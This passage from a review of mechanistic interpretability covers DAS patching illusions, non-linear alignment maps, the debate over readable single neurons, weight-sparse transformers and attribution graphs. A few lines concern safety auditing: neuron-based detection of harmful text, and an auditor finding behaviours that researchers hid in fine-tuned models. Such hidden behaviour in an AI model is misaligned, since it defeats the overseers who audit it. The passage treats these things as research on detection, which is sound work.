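This changes the output in the intended way if v differs between the two runs and later layers respond to it. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The value along the disconnected direction differs between the runs but does not affect the output. The dormant direction can affect the output, but its value is the same in both runs.

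Suppose an activation is (2, 0) in run A and (−2, 0) in run B, and only the second number affects later layers. The first number is disconnected because later layers ignore it, and the second is dormant because it is 0 in both runs. Replacing run B's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 with run A's changes run B's activation to (0, 2). This raises the second number to 2 and so changes the output. A researcher might conclude that v represents the property that distinguishes the two runs, even though the network doesn't use the only number that differed between them.

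MLP layers have many disconnected directions. If a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, its output matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space to zero. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to represent the position of a name in the name task, even though the layer contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit.

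They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on how the model uses it supported that result. They conclude that patching the residual stream is less likely to mislead than patching inside an MLP, and that a change in the output isn't enough evidence on its own.

The same problem may affect attempts to edit facts. Researchers use rank-one edits, which are simple changes to one weight matrix, to alter facts a model has learned. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. The edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain an earlier finding that editing a layer can change a fact whether or not the layer stores it.

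Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. In the adding network, for example, the output depends only on 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂. This quantity is 7 for both (1, 2, 4) and (5, 1, 1), so the one direction that affects the output is dormant for this pair of inputs. Copying a + b from the second input to the first still changes the output to 10, as the algorithm predicts. The direction for a + b is an equal mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, yet it represents a + b on every input.

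Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to the way Makelov's team ran its training and evaluation, although they say the examples advanced the field. The adding network supports the first part of their reply, since splitting a direction into a disconnected part and a dormant part doesn't prove the explanation wrong. The case against the MLP direction depends more on separate evidence that the layer hardly matters.

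Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, because a layer could contain two subspaces that both carry the information but cancel each other's effects. The layer as a whole would then seem unimportant, even though patching one subspace would reveal a real part of the computation. They consider this unlikely because their results suggest that similar directions exist in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, so the model would need a pair of cancelling subspaces in each of those layers.

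### A map that does the computing

DAS can only rotate an activation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test becomes meaningless without it. Under a few other assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some invertible map aligns the two perfectly.

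The key assumption is that every input produces a different activation in every layer. No information about the input is then lost, and a sufficiently complex map can recover it. For a network that adds three numbers by some unknown method, the map could pass the test for a + b as follows:

1. Work out from each activation what a, b and c are.
2. Compute a + b and put the result in a chosen coordinate.
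3. After the swap, work out that the answer should be 12, and choose an activation that makes the rest of the network output 12.

The last step also requires every layer to have, for each possible output, at least one activation that leads to it. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. The map computes a + b, so the network doesn't have to. A rotation can't do this because each new coordinate is only a weighted sum of the old ones.

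The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training would find it. To test whether training would, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network, starting with the equality task from Geiger and colleagues. With a rotation, the algorithm aligned much less well with the third layer than with earlier ones, which seems to show where the network represents the equalities. With the non-linear map, this difference disappeared and the IIA was almost perfect in every layer. Even a network with random weights reached an IIA of more than 80%.

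They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task. Their algorithm uses one variable to record whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening list, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet models of every size reached 100% IIA with random weights.

The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began, which shows how much the map contributes. Scores for a rotation tracked the model's own ability much more closely but sometimes exceeded its accuracy, so even a linear map may contribute some of the computation.

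### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps makes the test meaningful again, because a rotation can't perform arbitrary computations. But it also assumes that networks represent information linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, as Llama-3.1 may do with the carry digit, DAS may give that variable a low score even though the network uses it.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed principle for doing so. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem, and Hewitt and Liang tried to solve it by also training each probe on random labels.

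*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that linguistic theory can also supply explicit constraints on which maps are acceptable, and that experiments could then prove those constraints wrong. Researchers would then have less room to choose a map just because it scores well, though only for variables that linguistic theory describes.

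Researchers can also test on inputs that differ more from the training inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names instead of a general rule. But it worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual held-out test would not have exposed the problem.

The private test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes this harder test for the name task, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The team that used the non-linear versions of DAS submitted no results for that task, so their methods have not yet been tested on it.

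Circuit searches give the researcher less freedom than learned maps, since they mostly choose which existing parts to keep. They can still find a subnetwork that the full model doesn't normally use, as may have happened with the two name-task circuits that share few edges. A learned map can also add a computation that the network never performs, so a high IIA is convincing only if the same kind of map, trained the same way, scores much lower on a copy of the network with random weights.

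## Are single neurons readable units after all?

A direction or map that researchers have trained may succeed partly because of the training. A network's own neurons don't have this problem, because nobody fitted them to a hypothesis. If researchers could read neurons directly, they could study many behaviours without first training a dictionary. By 2023 much of the field had given up on reading single neurons, but in 2026 several groups argued that this was too early.

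### The case against neurons

The best-known evidence against neurons as readable units is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which Olah and colleagues described in *Zoom In*. Szegedy and colleagues had already examined vision models in 2013 and found single neurons no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. If that holds in general, a neuron deserves no more attention than any other direction in the network's activation space.

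For language models, the most discouraging result came from a 2023 OpenAI project that tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically:

1. GPT-4 reads text excerpts marked with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts.
3. The explanation's score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations.

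Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at Goodfire, says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 5,200 neurons, or about 1.7%, counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He also recalls an Anthropic study from the same year in which a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

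A neuron in the OpenAI project could score low because it had no coherent meaning, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because GPT-4 described the pattern correctly but then predicted the activations badly.

### Circuits made of neurons

SAEs also seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons, as Marks and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons used the wrong units. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had treated the coordinates of this output vector as the neurons. But the output has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be meaningful.

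Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B with the real neurons. They used 300 pairs of prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to score each unit's effect on the model's choice of verb. They kept the highest-scoring units, set all other units of the same kind to their averages, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. They also ablated only the selected units, which should remove all of the model's preference for the right verb.

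With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of real neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. That remaining difference disappeared when the researchers switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass instead of the ten their version of integrated gradients needed. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. That count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons at each position.

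RelP needed an extra rule for the neurons in recent models. In Llama and many other models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

Here g is the "gate" and σ is the same S-shaped function that a linear probe uses. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7. With g = −3 and the same u, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only about −0.3. Multiplying each factor of a product by its gradient counts the credit twice. For factors of 2 and 3, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12 for an output of 6. RelP therefore halves the credit on each side, so that the total is 6.

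The formula also allows strongly negative activations, such as −5.7 when g = 3 and u = −2. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a strongly negative activation adds a large multiple of the opposite vector. Researchers often describe the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and call them its two poles.

The comparison slightly favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include error terms. Arora and colleagues reached the same conclusion for two Gemma 2 models with different SAEs. Neurons also needed much smaller circuits than the other units when the researchers scored them without contrasting prompts, a setting closer to ordinary text.

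But subject–verb agreement is a simple task, and these circuits explain only part of it. The researchers left the attention heads running normally while they ablated neurons, so the circuits leave out how information moves between words. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task does cover heads, but it leaves the MLPs intact. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to keep 80% of the performance, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

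### One neuron for "say a capital"

Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with high scores. They used automatic descriptions of the model's neurons from an earlier project to pick out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these neurons into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

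To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a constant and looked at the model's most likely next word. This changed the word for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

One neuron in layer 23, found and steered without a dictionary, had a large effect on its own. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling its activation to somewhere between zero and twice the normal value could change the model's first choice from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

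However, most of the circuit remains unexplained, since only 23 of its 257 neurons are readable. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Some descriptions fit only loosely, such as "words ending in 'un'" for a neuron in the "say Austin" group. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

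A smaller experiment on Gemma-2-2B suggests why earlier researchers may have overlooked such neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory forum post, reports that neurons in this model are active above a threshold on 10–25% of tokens, which makes the layer look highly distributed. Neurons with a high product of activation and gradient behaved in a more structured way. Activation measures only how strongly a neuron fires, while the product also reflects whether the output depends on it.

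### The V-shaped neuron

Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits can be short, but did not claim that most neurons have a clear meaning. Cammarata made that stronger claim in his essay of 15 October 2026. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now thinks its two main examples of polysemanticity were mistakes.

He reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. This reading predicts responses that the label "cats and cars" does not. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for foxes' faces but not for a dobermann's. The essay, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I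 Can See Everything*, describes more than a hundred such neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting one pose or outline across many objects.

The reading is plausible, but it doesn't completely replace the old one. The original description also included cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. A decisive test would compare the neuron's response to V shapes unrelated to cats or cars with its response to cats and cars whose V shape is hidden.

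The other example in *Zoom In* was a car feature that seemed to spread from one dedicated neuron into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. For this to be superposition, some later part of the network must also recover the car feature from the combination, as the output layer does in the toy models. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that he knows of no published circuit that both spreads a feature this way and recovers it.

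### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

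The two explanations predict different groupings. Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so their meanings need not be related. Under recursive generalization, each new response is close to one the neuron already had. When neurons are scarce, superposition predicts more unrelated mixtures, while Cammarata expects broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car.

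He tested this by training versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with architectural changes that help the deeper layers learn. The original model had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. In a changed version with the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He reports that the networks are broadly legible at every size, and that the smaller ones have coarser neurons. This is his best evidence, because a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original was hard to interpret if a network of the same size avoids the problem. However, it covers only one family of image models and depends on his own judgement of interpretability.

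Recursive generalization can also seem to explain neurons that didn't develop that way, because a chain of small steps can link almost any two concepts. Finding a chain afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the neuron followed it. Checkpoints saved during training are a better test because they show whether "diy" came between "iy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow in this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Making the case statistically would require predicting a neuron's next offshoot from an early checkpoint and counting how often the prediction succeeds.

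### Why 90% and 1.7% measure different things

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. thezvi points out that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, though readers quickly compared them.

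The two figures come from different models and count different things. The 2023 figure counts whole neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict from an explanation, while the newer one counts poles judged to have one main job. Cammarata says his figure also depends on how far down the range of activations the auditor looks. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if the auditor ignores the weak responses or accepts them as related.

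The share of a neuron's activation that a label covers can depend heavily on how weak activations are weighted. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000, always about the Titanic, and 0.5 on one token in 100, about many other things. Per 10,000 tokens, the strong activations add up to 10 and the weak ones to 50, so the label "Titanic" covers a sixth of the total. If a researcher squares the activations first, as measures of explained variance roughly do, the totals are 100 and 25, and the label covers four fifths.

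Cammarata also re-audited GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The two projects' standards still differ, even though the model is the same and the sampling error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way. To tell whether the new result comes from better tools or a looser definition, researchers would have to apply the 2023 scoring procedure to the new descriptions of the same neurons.

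*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains why such disagreements are hard to settle. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the V-shape neuron arguably has a short description but would be a poor detector of cats.

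Cammarata says that no single score matters much, and that he kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

### Removing the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed on 10 November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata also co-wrote this paper, and Goodfire published both texts on its website. Goodfire had earlier written that neurons, heads and layers "don't always map to individual, interpretable computations", so the two 2026 texts are a change of position for some of the company's research.

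The model is a mixture of experts, so its MLP layers consist of many smaller networks, and each token uses only a few of them. Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have turned out unreadable. Neurons might rarely play identifiable roles on their own. They might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or they might be hard to describe precisely enough to predict when they fire.

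To find out which activations matter, the researchers first ablated the weakest activations of the expert neurons in each run and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Ablating the weakest 92.2% increased the loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2.0 before the ablation, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would give the correct token about 6% less probability on a typical prediction. Neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd.

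This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, since a description of them covers most of what the model uses. But 7.8% of the activations is still a lot. A layer that computed 4,000 activations for a token would keep 312. A small average loss can also hide a large effect on rare behaviour, as when the SAEs that Smith and colleagues tested lost information about harmful intent despite a small average error. Someone who wants to rule out a rare, dangerous behaviour would have to check how the weak activations affect that behaviour.

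### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different functions each neuron has. Comparing the texts that activate a neuron can mislead, because texts that look unrelated may share something that the network uses. They therefore traced the circuit around each of the neuron's important firings, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use its output, and grouped similar circuits into "modes". A neuron has several modes if different earlier neurons drive it in different contexts, or if later neurons use its output differently.

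Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had only a few important modes. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This definition has an advantage over reading a neuron's top examples because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. But the number of modes still depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same, so "one mode" is partly the researcher's choice. It also matters whether neurons have fewer or clearer modes than arbitrary combinations of neurons. Szegedy and colleagues' finding makes this comparison essential, and Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions in this part of their work. Their headline figures describe only the neurons, so those figures alone cannot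 establish that neurons are a better choice than other directions.

### Predicting, simulating and triggering a neuron

AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways.

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** a model predicted the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers put these predictions into the network in place of the real values. In the range of strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron causes, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
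- **Input synthesis:** a model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds. Most random text is unrelated to what a given neuron responds to, so even a vague description can separate it from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. A hard test would use passages that are close to the description but do not make the neuron fire. If a neuron fires rarely, even an accurate judge can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it does not. The judge then correctly flags 95 passages but also flags 495 in which the neuron is silent, so only 16% of the flagged passages are correct.

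Simulation is a more demanding test because a description can't score well just by being plausible. The values it predicts have to recover performance when they replace the neuron's real activations. Suppose ablating a neuron increases the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement would recover 0.008 of this. A score of 73% means that the simulated values recover about 0.0058. This test also partly addresses the concern raised by Heap and colleagues, whose SAE descriptions scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. A random network predicts text no better than chance, so simulated activations have no useful performance to restore.

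However, the score covers only one neuron at a time. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulated ones, the errors might cancel or accumulate, so an explanation of a whole behaviour would need to be tested by replacing the neurons together. Similarly, the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many.

If text written to fit a description activates a neuron more strongly than any natural example, that is good evidence that the description captures something the neuron responds to, but not that the description is complete. For example, text packed with mentions of Colorado could activate the Colorado neuron extremely strongly, but we still wouldn't know whether the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

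### Combinations of readable neurons

The essay drew unusually strong reactions. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, some OpenAI employees praised it as a historic moment, at a time when OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Several interpretability researchers were more reserved. They published their objections to the essay in October, before Tigges and colleagues released their measurements.

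IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports a further worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

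The plural example from the discussion of probes shows that this worry doesn't depend on polysemantic neurons. Each neuron's activation closely follows an unrelated number z, and only the difference between the two activations reveals whether the noun is plural. An auditor would label both neurons "z", and the label would predict their activations well, but plurals would not appear in any list of single-neuron labels. Real networks need not store anything this way, but if they did, an audit of one neuron at a time would not reveal it.

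Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations matter, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University told the magazine that the essay is little more than a hunch and that the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. He also thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

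Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a label for a neuron is a small part of an explanation. "Fires on the Titanic" describes when a neuron is active, but not how the weights compute that activation or how thousands of other neurons combine with it to produce an answer. Potts's criticism applies less to the November paper, which measures how neurons affect the model's predictions, though that paper doesn't solve the problem of combining them either.

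### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached related conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which connects two inputs that look unrelated. The neuron's automatic description, based on when it is active, does not mention John.

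In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Contributing one concept at a time is a more lenient standard than having one meaning. The John neuron meets it because it promotes the same word each time, even though the two Johns have nothing else in common. "Promotes John" may be a good explanation for a researcher who wants to predict the model's next word, but this neuron alone wouldn't show whether the model is representing passwords or the Bible.

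To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many individually readable neurons, so finding readable neurons does not show that behaviour depends on only a few of them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. As steering directions, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. The detection results resemble those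 for SAEs, which were also worse detectors than ordinary probes, but neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives contrary evidence from AlexNet, an older image model, where neurons provided less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components. This could be consistent with Cammarata's account, since he blames older architectures for unreadable deep layers, but neurons would have to do better in the same comparison on a modern network. Arora and colleagues also suspect that architecture matters. They suggest that gated neurons may let a network store more features without losing sparsity, and note that mixtures of experts enforce sparsity directly.

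### Networks trained with few connections

Developers can also design a network to have readable circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need.

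One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit found for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. A person can follow every step and connection in this circuit, whereas Arora and colleagues' circuits for Llama have around 100,000 connections.

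Across the tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models with a similar training loss. At a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability.

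A readable sparse model also doesn't explain a dense one, because two networks can do the same task differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and learning maps between their activations. They describe the results as preliminary. Part of any match may come from training the maps, which is the kind of difficulty that using neurons was supposed to avoid.

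## How are components grouped into functional units?

It is hard to follow a computation by reading hundreds of separate neuron descriptions, so Arora and colleagues sorted neurons into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin" to explain how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names a state capital. Groups also make experiments easier to design, because a prediction such as "without the Texas group, the model will name another state's capital" concerns one unit instead of dozens. But researchers can group the same parts in several ways, and the results don't always agree.

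### Four criteria and where they disagree

Researchers have put two parts in the same group because:

- they do the same job in a circuit, like the three name mover heads that copy "Mary" in the name task
- they have similar connections to other parts, or write in similar directions
- they are active on the same inputs
- intervening on them changes the output in the same way.

Grouping components by activity can conflict with grouping them by effect, as Wang and colleagues' circuit shows. The name mover heads and the negative name mover heads both act at the final word and attend to names, so grouping by activity could put them together. But they have opposite effects on the output, so ablating a mixed group could change little even if every head in it mattered.

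Connections and activity can also disagree. Researchers call the fixed connection between two transcoder features a "virtual weight". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found that among millions of features, some have large virtual weights between them but are never active together. These connections have no effect on real text. To discount them, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of joint activity:

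adjusted weight = virtual weight × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and target features. Suppose two source features each have a virtual weight of 2 to the same target. If one has an average strength of 3, weighted by the target's strength, its adjusted weight is 6. If the other is never active at the same time as the target, its adjusted weight is 0.

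With this adjustment, the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature made much more sense. But it can also hide real connections. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active at the same time, so the adjusted weight between them is 0 however important the connection is.

Some methods also merge a single feature's activations at different positions. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues average each feature over all the patches of an image, because many patches contain similar information. This greatly simplifies the circuits, but it would work badly for the name task, where the model relies on the position of the repeated name.

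### Heads shared by two tasks

If a group of heads is a real unit, it might do the same job in more than one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium. They found that this larger model also has the name-task circuit. They then traced the circuit for questions such as "What colour is the pencil?", asked about a table that holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. In both tasks, the model has to detect a repeated word and use it to decide which earlier word to copy.

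The researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head were only in the name-task circuit, and three "content gatherer" heads were only in the colour-task circuit. The content gatherers direct the mover heads towards the object the question is about, while the inhibition heads direct them away from a particular word.

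GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads left it at 49.9%. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but their signal didn't help because they spread it over all the colours. The researchers then adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more like the name-task circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name-task circuit. This result is better evidence of a shared unit than the overlap alone, because the same head could do different jobs in the two tasks.

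Other tasks share much less. Merullo and colleagues report essentially no overlap between the name-task and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, though they say they have no exact way to measure overlap. Overlap between two tasks is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits found by two searches for the same task would overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues later found that repeated searches can select quite different edges.

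### How an attribution graph is built

Attention heads are large units, and GPT-2 Medium has only 384 of them. Features are much more numerous, so grouping them matters more. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that traces how features affect one another on a single prompt. The result is called an attribution graph.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. A feature in an ordinary transcoder contributes to the output of one MLP layer, but a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the layer where it reads the residual stream and to every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

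ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a_k lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} contains the directions they write to layer ℓ. Training reduces the reconstruction error at every layer and penalises active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models, has 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average.

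A cross-layer transcoder already does some grouping. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer, but it may also have removed real steps. In the graph from the separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this.

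The researchers then build the graph in four steps:

1. Replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder to get a "replacement model".
2. For the chosen prompt, add the transcoder's errors back in as separate nodes, and fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values in the original run. The outputs then match the original model's exactly.
3. Calculate the edge from each active feature to each later one by multiplying the first feature's strength by the weight of the connection.
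4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Without the corrections in step 2, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

Since attention and normalisation are fixed, a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2.4 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.9 from a "state" feature and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.6. The graph shows where the 2.4 and 0.9 come from, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so the 0.3 remains unexplained.

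Pruning has to count indirect influence as well. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence along all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.1 directly from "Texas". If "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas", the total influence of "Texas" on the output is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

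To measure what pruning loses, the researchers calculate completeness, the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining features account for. On one prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and gave 0.70.

### Hand-made supernodes and the Dallas example

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand into supernodes. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features promote the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one unit.

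A supernode groups features by what they do on a particular prompt, so its members may have little in common elsewhere. The supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Grouping also helps when features are too specific. The researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, so a general "say during" unit exists only if someone combines several narrower features.

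In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their attribution graph suggests that the model first recalls the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since published replications and extensions of the attribution graph work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

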